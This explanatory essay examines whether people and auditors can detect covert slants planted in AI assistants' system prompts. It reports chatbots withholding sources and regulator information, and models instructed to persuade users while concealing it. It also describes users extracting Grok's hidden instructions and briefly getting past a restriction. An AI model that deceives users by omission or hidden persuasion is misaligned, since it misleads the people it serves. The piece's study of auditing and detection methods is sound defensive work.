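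Comparison is a plausible explanation, but these studies don't establish it, because the cases also differ in other ways. People are more alert to slant in politics than in the weighting of farm data, and Grok's users were discussing its answers in public. A proper test would give two groups the same slanted answer, show one group an unslanted version as well, and ask both whether they noticed a slant.

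Such a test would also have to include people who see only a balanced answer, because some people will perceive bias in anything they disagree with. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 percent of readers call a slanted answer biased and 25 percent say the same about a balanced one. The slant then accounts for only 5 of the 30 points, and an operator who receives complaints about both answers would have trouble telling the two kinds of complaint apart.

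## Do people notice slanted sources and missing information?

Comparison is harder when the slant is an omission. A traveller can see and question the praise if an insider makes the travel company's assistant promote one airline. But if the insider makes it leave out a cheaper rival, the traveller sees a list of flights with correct times and fares. Only someone who already knows that the rival flies the route can tell that it is missing.

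Even that person can find an innocent explanation, because every answer leaves out most of what it could include. An assistant that recommends three flights out of 40 omits 37, and nobody expects it to justify each omission. Omissions, like the ban on goblins, also have few visible side effects.

An assistant that searches the web can mislead readers through its choice of sources without saying anything false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a search for the biggest spreader of misinformation returns 20 articles, and 12 of them name the same man. If the assistant drops those 12 and summarises the other eight, every sentence in its answer may be accurate and every citation genuine, but the reader still gets a false impression of what the 20 articles say overall.

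### Grok's missing sources, February 2025

Grok's instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation was similar. xAI released Grok 3 in mid-February 2025, and within days the chatbot had called Musk the biggest spreader of misinformation, according to The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025). By 23 February, X users were reporting the instruction.

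The users found the line by getting Grok to reveal its instructions. According to eWeek, someone asked Grok to print all the instructions it followed when sourcing an answer about the biggest disinformation spreader on X, and the line was in the list. VentureBeat traces the screenshots to a user who goes by Wyatt Walls. xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin confirmed that the line was real.

*xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that Babuschkin said an employee had pushed the change without asking anyone for confirmation, thinking it would help. He added that the employee had come from OpenAI and had not fully absorbed xAI's culture, that Musk was not involved, and that the company reverted the change as soon as people pointed it out. The Decoder reports that xAI's reviewers had missed the change before a larger update went live.

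By this account, an employee changed a deployed prompt without approval, but nothing in it suggests that they tried to hide the line from colleagues. Babuschkin argued that the episode showed the benefit of keeping the prompts open. The Decoder saw a contradiction, because the prompt also told Grok never to display it. Babuschkin replied that this rule only kept Grok from accidentally including the prompt in its answers.

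People discovered the instruction within about a week of Grok 3's release, but it's less clear that anyone noticed the missing sources. The user who asked for the instructions might have been suspicious because Grok's answer had changed, or just curious about how Grok chose its sources. Users had reason to keep asking about Musk that week, since Grok's criticism of its own maker was already news. An instruction to ignore reports about a less famous person would probably have attracted fewer questions.

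VentureBeat reports that Walls briefly got Grok past the restriction, and Grok then accused both men in crude language.

Two months later, in April, The Decoder asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X. Grok no longer named Musk or Trump and said the biggest source was hard to identify. Grok 2 and Grok 3 both kept giving this answer to rephrased and follow-up questions, which the site took as a sign of deliberate modification. But xAI said the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suggested that the company might be using other controls, such as fine-tuning, and reported that Babuschkin replied "Good point" to a call for openness about them.

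The change may have a more innocent cause. Both models could search the web, which by April contained many articles about the dispute, and Grok's answers had varied with the wording of the question even in February. A reporter who remembered the earlier answers could see that something was missing, but could not trace the change to an instruction.

### WhatsApp's hidden notes, October 2026

The second case involves a customer support chatbot and a company's own policy. On 8 October 2026, Redact, an American firm that sells tools for deleting personal content, found text in WhatsApp's help pages that browsers did not display. It then read all 545 pages linked from the help centre. Saltman counts 102 hidden blocks on 80 pages, with instructions for an AI on how to answer questions (*WhatsApp's Hidden Notes Told AI Not to Recommend a Regulator*, 2026).

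Saltman, who founded Redact, describes most of the blocks as harmless. Many explained a term or referred the user to another page, according to Clubic's *WhatsApp masquait dans ses pages d'aide des instructions*. Others protected users. One, for example, told the bot not to suggest that a minor give a false age, as TecnoAndroid's *WhatsApp, il chatbot di supporto aveva 102 istruzioni nascoste* reports. But two blocks concerned people in a dispute with the company:

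- On the page about deleting an account, a note covered people who had lost their phone or number and so could not delete the account themselves. The bot was to explain that WhatsApp deletes inactive accounts after 120 days, or 365 in the United States. It was not to recommend contacting a data protection authority or any other regulator.
- On the page about reporting and blocking, a note covered anyone who mentioned lawyers, courts or legal action. The bot was not to refer to privacy laws, even if the user had brought them up, and was to send legal questions to a qualified professional.

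WhatsApp's privacy policy for Europe states that people can complain to a regulator, information that the note on deletion withheld. According to Clubic, this right comes from Article 77 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law.

One of the two notes would be easier to notice from the bot's answers than the other. A man who has lost his phone asks how to delete his account and learns that he has to wait. The answer is relevant and correct, and if he has never heard of data protection authorities, he can't tell that it leaves them out. A woman who cites the GDPR and gets no response on that point can see that the bot is avoiding the subject. She might object, or she might assume that no company lets a chatbot discuss the law.

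Redact found the instructions in page code, not through either kind of conversation. They had appeared there because of a bug, according to WhatsApp. Without the bug, outsiders would have had only the bot's answers as evidence. Reporters later confirmed the text in archived copies of the pages from 9 October, according to RBC-Ukraine. Saltman found the notes still in place on the evening of 15 October and gone from all 80 pages by the early hours of 18 October.

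WhatsApp's spokesman, Joshua Breckman, said the company wants its support bots to give good advice about WhatsApp, not legal advice. He added that WhatsApp gives users transparent information about their data rights and how to exercise them, Infobae reports. This is a sensible reason for the note about legal disputes, since a bot that misinterpreted the law could harm both the user and the company. It explains the note on deletion less well, because telling someone that a regulator exists is closer to giving directions than legal advice, and WhatsApp's own policy does the same. The deletion note also barred the bot from suggesting that staff could delete an account manually. TecnoAndroid defends that part, saying WhatsApp may have good security reasons to refuse when it can't verify who is asking.

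It is not known how closely the bot followed the rules. TecnoAndroid points out that the investigation documents rules written for the assistant, not real conversations. Qi and colleagues found that models often fail to follow conditional rules, so the bot may have given some users the regulator's name anyway. The notes were removed from the pages, but that doesn't prove WhatsApp withdrew them from the bot. They may also have reached the model along with the help pages rather than in its system prompt, though users would be unable to see them either way.

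Because this was company policy, the case shows little about whether an insider could make a similar edit without being caught. WhatsApp employees who came across these notes had no particular reason to report them. An insider's colleagues might be more alert to an unapproved line, unless they also took it for ordinary legal caution.

### Choosing a book with a biased assistant

In both cases, outsiders found the actual instructions, so neither case shows what people notice from the answers alone. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested this in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* with 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each participant chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers had picked a fifth of the books at random to be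 sponsored.

Each participant used one of five versions of the shop. Afterwards, the researchers asked whether they had perceived any bias and, if so, which books the system had favoured. A participant's detection score is the share of the books they named that were sponsored, or zero if they reported no bias.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
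| Chatbot, sponsored books first, neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with an instruction to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with an instruction to persuade and conceal it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

*Results from Salvi and colleagues. Random choice would give about 20 percent in the middle column.*

Very few people noticed the bias when sponsored books were put at the top of the search page, but it also had almost no effect on their choices. The share who chose a sponsored book, 22.4 percent, was not reliably different from chance. This might not hold for rankings in general, because people browsing for a novel can rely on their own tastes, while someone who wants a fact may take the first result.

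The chatbot's persuasion had a large effect, and most people didn't notice they were being persuaded. Of those who used the openly persuasive chatbot, 22.3 percent reported any bias. When the chatbot was also instructed to conceal its intent, 14.6 percent did. The published figures imply that about 10 percent reported bias in the chatbot with neutral descriptions, so some of the 14.6 percent may have been generally suspicious without having noticed the persuasion. However, those who reported bias in the concealing chatbot named the right books 68 percent of the time, so many of them had noticed actual bias.

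Salvi and colleagues describe the concealed influence as nearly invisible, but concealment also made the chatbot less persuasive. Compared with the neutral chatbot, the persuasive one raised the share of people who chose a sponsored book by 34.4 points, and the concealing one raised it by 13.8. The detection score rose by 14.3 and 5.9 points, respectively. On these figures, the instruction to conceal cut both influence and detection to about 40 percent of their former size. The comparison is approximate because the researchers tested the concealing chatbot about two weeks after the others.

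An insider who accepts a smaller effect can thus expect fewer people to notice, which means manipulation isn't always obvious. But some people still noticed, and a popular chatbot has so many users that even a low detection rate could mean many of them notice.

The experiment is only indirect evidence about missing information, because the chatbot neglected the other books but never hid them. The persuasive chatbot's descriptions of sponsored books were on average 67 words longer than its descriptions of other books, and it often added caveats to the alternatives or described them flatly. Participants were more likely to choose a sponsored book in conversations where the chatbot did more of this. Lavish praise showed no such association, possibly because nearly every sponsored book received it. The models chose these tactics in response to each conversation, so Salvi and colleagues caution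 that the associations may not be causal.

Labels helped people identify the sponsored books but did little to change their choices. The drop from 61.2 to 55.5 percent could be due to chance. The researchers suggest that participants could see from the labels which books were sponsored, but not that the chatbot's arguments were part of the promotion.

Participants could also take one dollar instead of the book. After the researchers explained the experiment and revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the persuasion groups. Most people who had wanted the book still wanted it. This may mean that the chatbot had persuaded them, or only that a book can still appeal to people who know it was advertised to them.

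The researchers made detection harder by asking participants not to look the books up online, which left them without reviews to compare with the chatbot's descriptions. A shopper at home could check reviews in a minute, though many wouldn't bother for a seven-dollar book. Each participant also had only one session, whereas a regular customer might have begun to notice which books the chatbot favoured.

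### Advertisements that looked like references

An older experiment shows that people can notice a product in a chatbot's answer without realizing that it is being promoted. In *GenAI Advertising*, Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) built a chatbot on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o that inserted ads into its answers. They had 179 people each do several tasks with a version that had no ads, unlabelled ads or ads labelled "sponsored".

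There were almost eight ads per conversation, and between 67 and 88 percent of the participants who received them noticed products or brands in the answers. Fewer realised that these were ads. One participant assumed that the chatbot had mentioned the online course providers Coursera and LinkedIn because they were popular and trustworthy. Participants could also mistake the advertisers' links for references, and they rated the GPT-4o chatbot as more credible with unlabelled ads than with none.

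About half of the participants who were shown the "sponsored" icon said they had not noticed it. The paper's introduction presents this as half of the participants missing the ads altogether, but the question described in the results was about the icon, and people who overlooked it could still have noticed the brands.

Some participants realized at once that the chatbot was advertising. One, comparing it with other chatbots, thought it obvious that someone had instructed it to do so, "because most LLMs do not do that". Clumsy placement, the kind of spillover that a blunt instruction produces, also made the ads noticeable. One participant asked for help with a cover letter and found it inappropriate that the letter mentioned the design service Canva.

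Most participants began to regard the ads negatively only when the questionnaire asked about products and brands. In ordinary use nobody asks, so their earlier trust is probably a better guide to how people react. The study is mainly of historical interest, since the models are old and people have had two more years to get used to chatbots. Still, its participants had a fair chance of noticing the ads, because the chatbot advertised whenever an answer was even remotely relevant to the product. If it had left a product out instead, its answers would have shown no sign of the omission.

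### Who opens the sources?

Citations should help because readers can check them, but few seem to do so. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses browsing data that 900 American adults agreed to share, including 68,879 Google searches from March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary, people clicked on a link inside it in 1 percent of visits, according to the passage reprinted in Pixel Envy's *Google A.I. Summaries and Search Traffic*. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits with a summary and 15 percent of visits without one.

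According to PPC Land, Google called the method flawed and the set of searches unrepresentative. One weakness of the comparison between 8 and 15 percent is that Google may show summaries mainly for questions that a short text can answer, and people might click less after such questions even without a summary. This objection matters less for the 1 percent, which is a simple count of clicks. Clicks were also rare in the experiment by Tang and colleagues, where only seven of the 179 participants clicked on any link the chatbot gave them.

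A reader can learn something from a source without opening it. If an answer about a strike cites three employers' associations and no union, the names alone suggest a slant. People may also check sources more carefully when choosing a medical treatment than when looking up a film star's age, so even if the average rate of checking is low, it could be higher for important decisions.

But even opening every link would not reveal an omission, because it only lets the reader check whether each source supports what the assistant wrote. In the example of the 20 articles, all eight remaining citations would pass this check. To find the 12 missing articles, the reader would have to run a separate search, and would need a reason to think it was worth the trouble.

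### What outsiders can count

A sceptic can fairly reply that citations leave a record. A single answer that omits a newspaper proves nothing, but if an assistant never cites that newspaper in a thousand answers about subjects the newspaper covers, counting the citations easily reveals the gap. Framing is harder to count because someone has to judge whether one description is warmer than another. Slanted sourcing could therefore be harder than framing for readers to notice but easier for researchers to measure.

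Outsiders already count the sources that AI systems cite. Pew compared the sites listed in Google's AI summaries with those in standard search results. Search Engine Roundtable quotes Pew's finding that one group of sites made up a similar share of both, with 17 percent in the standard results. An unexplained difference between two such lists would be a reason to investigate.

The people and organizations an assistant leaves out are also unusually well placed to catch the omission, even if ordinary customers notice nothing. The rival airline knows its routes and fares, and it loses money whenever the assistant fails to mention them. Its staff could ask for flights from Oslo to Rome every morning and see whether their own appear. A newspaper can do the same with its reporting, and a regulator can ask a support bot where to complain.

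This works only if the omission harms someone who is watching. When a support bot doesn't tell people about a regulator, the regulator loses no sales and may never learn of the complaints it didn't receive. A small charity or a local newspaper may not have time to test every popular assistant.

The count may also be low because a newspaper blocks the assistant's software from reading its site, puts its articles behind a paywall or covers the subject badly. The count would reveal the gap but wouldn't show whether an instruction caused it. Similarly, The Decoder could see in April 2025 that Grok had stopped naming Musk but couldn't establish why.

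Citations also don't help people notice a missing fact when it is in a source the assistant cites, or when a single source is enough to answer the question. WhatsApp's bot could have answered every question about a lost phone by citing the company's help page on deleting accounts. The citation would have been correct, and counting sources would not have revealed a problem.

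## Can systematic testing find what individual users miss?

Counting an assistant's citations is a simple behavioural audit, a test that puts many questions to a model and compares the answers across versions, times or opposed topics. Individual users usually have nothing to compare an answer with. A traveller sees one list of flights, but an auditor can collect hundreds from before and after an edit to the system prompt and check whether one airline appears more often.

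A before-and-after comparison shows little if it uses too few answers. In July 2025, MS NOW's *Elon Musk has created an AI monster* contrasted Grok's new claims about Jewish executives in Hollywood with an older reply, found by NBC News, that had criticised such claims as antisemitic myths. The article also warned that Grok's answers to the same prompt vary, which makes it hard to tie any one of them to a specific cue. Two answers were suggestive in this case because the change was so extreme, but they would be almost worthless for detecting a slight lean towards an airline.

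### How an audit works

An audit of the travel company's assistant could have four steps:

1. The auditor writes a fixed set of questions, such as requests for a flight on each of several hundred routes.
2. The auditor puts them to the assistant before and after a suspected edit, each in a new conversation.
3. Someone who doesn't know which version gave an answer scores it as favouring the airline or not.
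4. The auditor compares the two shares of favourable answers and calculates whether chance could explain the difference.

Comparing an assistant's answers from before and after an edit requires planning, because testers need either saved answers from before the edit or a way to run the old version. Comparing each week only with the previous one can also miss a gradual change, since a lean that grows by one percentage point a week may never produce a noticeable jump. Comparing every week with the same early baseline avoids this problem.

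People or another model can do the scoring. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated the political slant of chatbots' answers to 30 questions. On 18 of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the answers as left-leaning. So people can perceive a lean when asked to look for one, although these raters judged the models' ordinary answers, not the effect of an edited system prompt.

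The number of answers needed depends mainly on the size of the shift. If the share of favourable answers is *p*₁ before the edit and *p*₂ after it, the approximate number needed from each version is

n = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

This formula assumes 5 percent significance, so the test gives a false alarm one time in 20 when nothing has changed, and 80 percent power, so it detects a real shift of this size four times in five. The 7.85 is about (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values from the normal distribution for that significance level and power. The part in square brackets measures the random variation in the two shares.

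| Favourable answers before and after | Answers needed from each version |
|---|---|
| 50% and 70% | 90 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 |
| 50% and 51% | 39,200 |

*Calculated from the formula and rounded.*

Halving the shift roughly quadruples the number of answers needed, because the sample-size formula divides by the square of the difference. A newspaper or a rival airline could still collect a few thousand answers, but a customer never will. Someone who correctly scored ten answers from each version would have only about a 15 percent chance of getting a significant result, even for the shift from 50 to 70 percent.

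### Ninety answers to one question

The formula treats every answer as independent evidence. If the auditor asks about a single route 90 times, the answers may be strong evidence that the assistant's advice on that route has changed, but they are weak evidence about its advice on flights in general, because a new timetable on that route could have caused the change.

Statisticians adjust for this by dividing the number of answers by 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ, where *m* is the number of answers per question and ρ measures how alike the answers to the same question are. The value of ρ is 0 if they are no more alike than answers to different questions, and 1 if the model always answers a question the same way. With nine questions, ten answers to each and a ρ of 0.5, the 90 answers provide only about as much information as 16 independent ones.

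Asking both versions the same questions helps, because any tendency a question has to draw a certain answer affects both sides of the comparison. The results still depend on which questions are asked, since an edit may change the answers to some and not others. An auditor usually learns more about a whole subject by adding new questions than by repeating old ones.

### A test for any change in the answers

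Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, tried an audit that doesn't require anyone to score the answers. They adapted a method that Levin and colleagues designed to test whether two services use the same system prompt.

For each experiment, the researchers had GPT-4o write five open-ended questions on a broad subject. They collected several answers to each question under two system prompts and converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then averaged the embeddings for each prompt and measured how similar the two averages were.

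To see how much difference chance alone could produce, they repeatedly mixed the two sets of answers to each question, split them at random and measured the similarity again. If fewer than 5 percent of the random splits had averages at least as far apart as the real ones, they counted the difference as a change.

They tried this on prompts that gave the model a religious worldview, on prompts that made it sympathise with a conspiracy theory without saying so, and on a version of Grok 4's published prompt that they rewrote to favour conservative Christian views. In some comparisons, they left the prompt unchanged to count false alarms.

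| Steering | Changed prompts detected | False alarms on unchanged prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Religious worldview | 222 of 231 | 3 of 69 |
| Unstated sympathy with a conspiracy theory | 185 of 186 | 2 of 114 |
| Rewritten Grok 4 prompt | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

*Results from Kröger and Barkett. The first two rows add up the results for GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.*

In the second experiment, the questions were about general political issues such as inequality and schooling, and none mentioned the conspiracy theories. The test still detected the prompts, because they had changed answers on other subjects. An audit may therefore find spillover that is too slight for a reader to notice.

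But none of the steering instructions was limited to particular questions. If an insider's edit affected only flights from Oslo to Rome, five general questions about travel would probably miss it. Grok 4's perfect score is also limited evidence, since all 37 detections were of the same rewritten prompt.

A bigger weakness is that Kröger and Barkett never compared a neutral prompt with a slightly different neutral prompt. They compared slanted prompts with neutral ones, and unchanged prompts with themselves. They acknowledge that the method is very sensitive, and that Levin and colleagues could detect even typing errors in a system prompt. The test may therefore have detected an edit to the prompt or a change in the model's tone, rather than the ideology. If the operator of a live chatbot edits its prompt every few weeks for good reasons, the test might flag almost every edit.

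Testing more subjects produces more false alarms. An auditor who checks 20 subjects at the 5 percent level has a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests are independent and nothing has changed. Dividing the threshold by 20 brings the risk back to about 5 percent, but nearly doubles the sample required for each subject.

The method is therefore best suited to finding where a model's answers have changed. Somebody still has to read those answers and decide whether they now favour a side.

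### Looking for single manipulated answers

A model can also read answers one at a time and flag any that seem manipulative. This doesn't require an earlier version for comparison, but it has trouble with rare cases, even when the model seems accurate.

If an instruction steers 100 out of 10,000 answers, a detector that catches 90 percent of steered answers and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others will flag 90 steered answers and 495 unsteered ones. Only about 15 percent of the flagged answers were actually steered.

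Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr (2026), in *Unknown Unknowns*, measured how well models detect manipulation. They defined ten categories of "hidden intentions", including commercial and political manipulation, and set up two small models to produce answers with and without them. Other models then judged the answers. When given a description of the category to look for, GPT-4.1 missed 12 percent of the manipulated answers and wrongly flagged 10 percent of the clean ones. Most of the judges did considerably worse when they had to look for manipulation in general, which is closer to what an auditor has to do.

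| Judge | Manipulated answers missed | Clean answers flagged | Real alarms if 1% of answers are manipulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | 19% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 27% | 10% | 7% |
| o3 | 52% | 3% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 2% | 66% | 1.5% |

*Error rates from Srivastav and colleagues, averaged over the ten categories. The last column is calculated from those averages.*

The newer GPT-5.4 raised fewer false alarms than GPT-4.1 but missed more manipulation, so the researchers concluded that more capable models don't solve the problem. Giving the judges all ten definitions at once helped only partly, because GPT-5.4 then missed 18 percent but wrongly flagged 21 percent.

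Srivastav and colleagues regard their test as a best case for detection, because the manipulation was overt and confined to single answers. The test may have counted some correct observations as false alarms, because some answers contained more than one kind of manipulation and a judge could flag a kind other than the one on the label. The researchers note that this can't explain the high rates of missed cases.

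These results suggest that it would be hard to put a reliable warning on each slanted answer. They are less of a problem for an audit that compares versions, because the false alarms appear in both. The detector from the worked example would flag 5 percent of the answers from an assistant with no steering. If an edit steered 1 percent of the answers, the flagged share would rise to 5.85 percent. By the sample-size formula, an auditor could detect that rise with about 11,100 answers from each version, even though most of the individual alarms would still be wrong.

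Choosing the right questions would help much more. If the auditor asked only about flights, and the edit steered half of those answers, the share of answers flagged would rise from 5 to 47.5 percent. About 13 answers from each version would then be enough, although the formula is only rough for such small samples. An auditor who can guess who would benefit from a manipulation could therefore find it with an imperfect detector and relatively few answers, but even a very large audit could miss a slant that nobody thinks to test for.

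Srivastav and colleagues point out that, with real chatbots, people disagree about where helpful persuasion ends and manipulation begins. Comparing versions also avoids this difficulty, because an auditor can show that the answers have changed without deciding what a perfectly neutral answer would be. But the comparison would miss a slant that was there from the first version.

### Grok's politics under successive prompts

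The New York Times analysis, which put the same 41 political questions to Grok under successive system prompts, is the closest real case of an audit that found a gradual shift. Its results suggest that the answers' politics did not move steadily. According to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"*, the first update after the "MechaHitler" posts moved the answers significantly to the left, and xAI reversed that change days later. The Decoder reports that Grok said under the 8 July version that the number of genders was potentially infinite, but under the 11 July version it called that idea "subjective fluff" and said there were two. An auditor who compared only one date in May with one in early July could have missed either movement.

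A single score for all 41 questions could also have understated how much the prompts were changing Grok's answers. heise online reports that the answers to social questions moved left while those to economic questions moved right, and these shifts would offset each other in an average. The Decoder, however, says only that the social answers still leaned left.

More than half of the answers moved right, but that is hard to interpret without knowing how many moved left. If 21 answers had moved right and 20 left, the result would look like chance. If 21 had moved right, 5 left and 15 not at all, a split that lopsided would occur by chance only about once in 400 tries. The specific examples and the more neutral answers of Grok's business version make a real effect likely, but they don't show how large it was on a typical question.

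The reporters had reason to suspect political manipulation, so they knew what to ask about. If xAI had kept its prompts secret, they would also have had to collect the answers week by week as they appeared.

### What the developers' own tests would miss

Two large developers published tests for political bias in late 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions written by the company, five on each of 100 topics. The five ranged from an emotionally charged liberal question to an emotionally charged conservative one. GPT-5 graded the answers from 0 to 1 for five kinds of bias, such as presenting political opinions as the model's own or covering only one side. GPT-5 models scored about 30 percent lower for bias than earlier models, and most of the bias appeared in answers to charged questions.

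OpenAI also applied the grader to a sample of real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all responses, including recipes and computer code, showed signs of political bias. If, hypothetically, 1 percent of responses were about politics, up to 1 percent of those could be biased. A spokesperson later told Fox News that the estimate referred to "detectable" bias. That qualifier matters because any slant the grader misses is counted as no bias, and OpenAI did not report in its post how often that happens.

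Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested models with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair asked for help from opposite political perspectives, and a grader compared the quality of the answers. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. Claude Opus 4.1 was even-handed in 95 percent of pairs, Grok 4 in 96 percent, GPT-5 in 89 percent and Llama 4 in 66 percent. When GPT-5 graded a subsample, it agreed with Anthropic's grader 92 percent of the time, while human raters in a similar exercise agreed with each other only 85 percent of the time. Two models may still overlook the same slant, so their agreement doesn't show that the grades are accurate.

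Anthropic noted that system prompts can appreciably change the results, so a test of this kind could catch some edits, but it would be poor at catching narrow ones. Anthropic's test weights 150 topics equally, so an edit that made a model completely one-sided on a single topic would lower its overall score by at most 0.7 percentage points. Anthropic treats a gap of two or three points between models as very small. In OpenAI's test, a change on one topic could raise the average score by at most 0.01, compared with scores of 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. Scores for each topic would reveal more, but each would rest on only nine pairs in Anthropic's test or five questions in OpenAI's.

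Both tests are also limited in scope:

- OpenAI left out answers based on web search, so its test would not cover an instruction like the one that made Grok ignore critical sources in February 2025.
- Anthropic scored single replies to short requests, mainly about American politics, so a slant that emerged over a long conversation or concerned another country's elections could escape it.
- Neither test is designed to find an assistant that favours an airline.

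The timing of tests may matter even more. According to Mediaite's *Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias*, an Anthropic spokesman told the Washington Post that the company tests extensively for bias before every model launch. Those tests would miss a change an insider made to the system prompt three weeks after launch. OpenAI describes its evaluation as a way to track bias continually, which would be more useful if the evaluation were run on the live product with the current prompt.

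A company's good score doesn't settle whether its assistant leans, because other tests can give very different results. In a Washington Post test in June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 percent of its answers, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. The Post asked for 30-word answers, which leave little room for a second side, and a reporter scored them. OpenAI had tested a different model, and neither set of questions is obviously the right one. The disagreement matters less for detecting an edit, since either test could show a change if someone ran it before and after the edit.

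### What a reviewer can tell from the text

A reviewer who reads the prompt can find things that an audit would miss. A line favouring one airline on the route from Oslo to Rome might change too few answers to show up in any statistic, but its purpose would be obvious to anyone who read it. If the company keeps a record of changes, the reviewer only has to check the new lines, not all 25,000 words of a long prompt.

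Ordinary-looking lines are harder to catch. The instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's outburst in July 2025 were mostly about tone and engagement. Anthropic reported that in April 2026 it added an instruction to make its Claude models less wordy. Combined with other prompt changes, the instruction unexpectedly made the models worse at programming, and the company removed it four days later. A reviewer looking for political or commercial manipulation would have had no reason to object to a request for shorter answers.

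To learn what such a line does, someone has to remove it and run the questions again, as xAI did in its ablation. ice-ice-bear (2026), a programming blog, lists the safeguards Anthropic promised afterwards, including evaluating every system-prompt change on each model, with ablations, and building new tools to review and audit the changes.

Ablation becomes laborious when lines interact. With ten suspect lines, removing them one at a time takes ten tests, removing every pair takes another 45, and testing every combination takes 1,024 in total. If each test needs 1,560 answers, testing every combination requires about 1.6 million answers. Engineers would have to choose which combinations to try, so they could miss the one that causes the trouble.

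A model can show a slant that its prompt doesn't ask for. In July 2025, Grok 4 often looked up Musk's opinions before answering sensitive questions, although its prompt did not tell it to, according to The Decoder's *Grok 4 is not officially instructed to follow Musk's views* (2025). xAI, quoted by Willison, said the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions of its own, and so searched for what xAI or Musk had said. The company changed the prompt to discourage this and said it was working on a fix to the underlying model. A reviewer could have approved every line of the original prompt without predicting this behavior.

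Outsiders also can't be sure that a published prompt is complete. MS NOW raised the possibility that xAI had also changed Grok privately in July 2025. In October 2026, researchers found that every request they sent to Grok through its programming interface carried about 1,240 extra tokens that they could neither see nor remove, according to UA.News' *Grok chose Republicans in 92% of responses, while GPT chose Democrats*. Nobody outside the company can check whether the extra text is harmless.

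### From a shift to its cause

An audit can show that an assistant's answers changed in a particular week, but it can't alone show that a prompt edit caused the change, because the operator may also have updated the model, the search system or other software around it.

In early 2026, users complained for weeks that Claude Code had become worse. Willison (2026), in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, notes that they were right but that the models were not to blame. Three faults in the surrounding software had caused the decline, one of them the instruction to be less wordy. Each fault affected different users at different times, so the decline looked broad and inconsistent. At first, Anthropic could not reproduce the problems in its own evaluations or internal use, even though it had access to the models, prompts and software, and no one there was trying to conceal the faults.

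When the operator still has the old versions, it can separate a prompt edit from a model update by testing all four combinations. If the travel company changed both in the same week, it might get these results:

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 50% | 52% |
| New prompt | 68% | 70% |

*Invented shares of answers that favour the airline.*

The new prompt adds 18 points with either model, while the new model adds only two with either prompt, so the company should investigate the prompt. If the lean appeared only when the new prompt was used with the new model, the combination would be responsible, and the same prompt might have been harmless before the upgrade. Outsiders can rarely fill in even one column of such a table.

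Testers can sometimes switch off another component instead, such as web search. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* describes a study of nearly 500 races in the 2026 American midterm elections by Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh. When asked through their programming interfaces to name one candidate, Grok 4.7 recommended Republicans in 92 percent of its answers and GPT-6.1 Sol recommended Democrats in 97 percent. Parikh then repeated 30 of the races without web search. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24 of them, but Grok declined to choose in 27 and picked Democrats in the other three, UA.News reports.

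Parikh thinks GPT's preference comes from the model itself, and Grok's mostly from its searches and sources. The results fit this, but they don't show whether an instruction is responsible. Grok might search as it does because of its training, the search engine or the 1,240 hidden tokens. OpenAI objected that ordinary users don't see such answers, since the consumer version of ChatGPT declined to recommend a candidate when the researchers asked it the same question.

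Grok's answer on trans rights in the Washington Post's test is weak evidence that the topic got special treatment. The answer was exclusively right-leaning and matched Musk's public position, and The Decoder took this as a sign that someone had deliberately intervened. But Grok gave only right-leaning arguments in 33 percent of its answers, according to Mediaite, and a model trained to be generally more conservative could have given this one too.

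Operators can make causes easier to identify by releasing prompt changes gradually, which ice-ice-bear also lists among Anthropic's commitments for some kinds of change. If a random 5 percent of users get the new prompt first, the other 95 percent serve as a comparison group with the same model, software and news. Any difference between the groups is then probably due to the prompt. This works only for edits that go through the release process, and xAI said the May 2025 edit to Grok bypassed that process.
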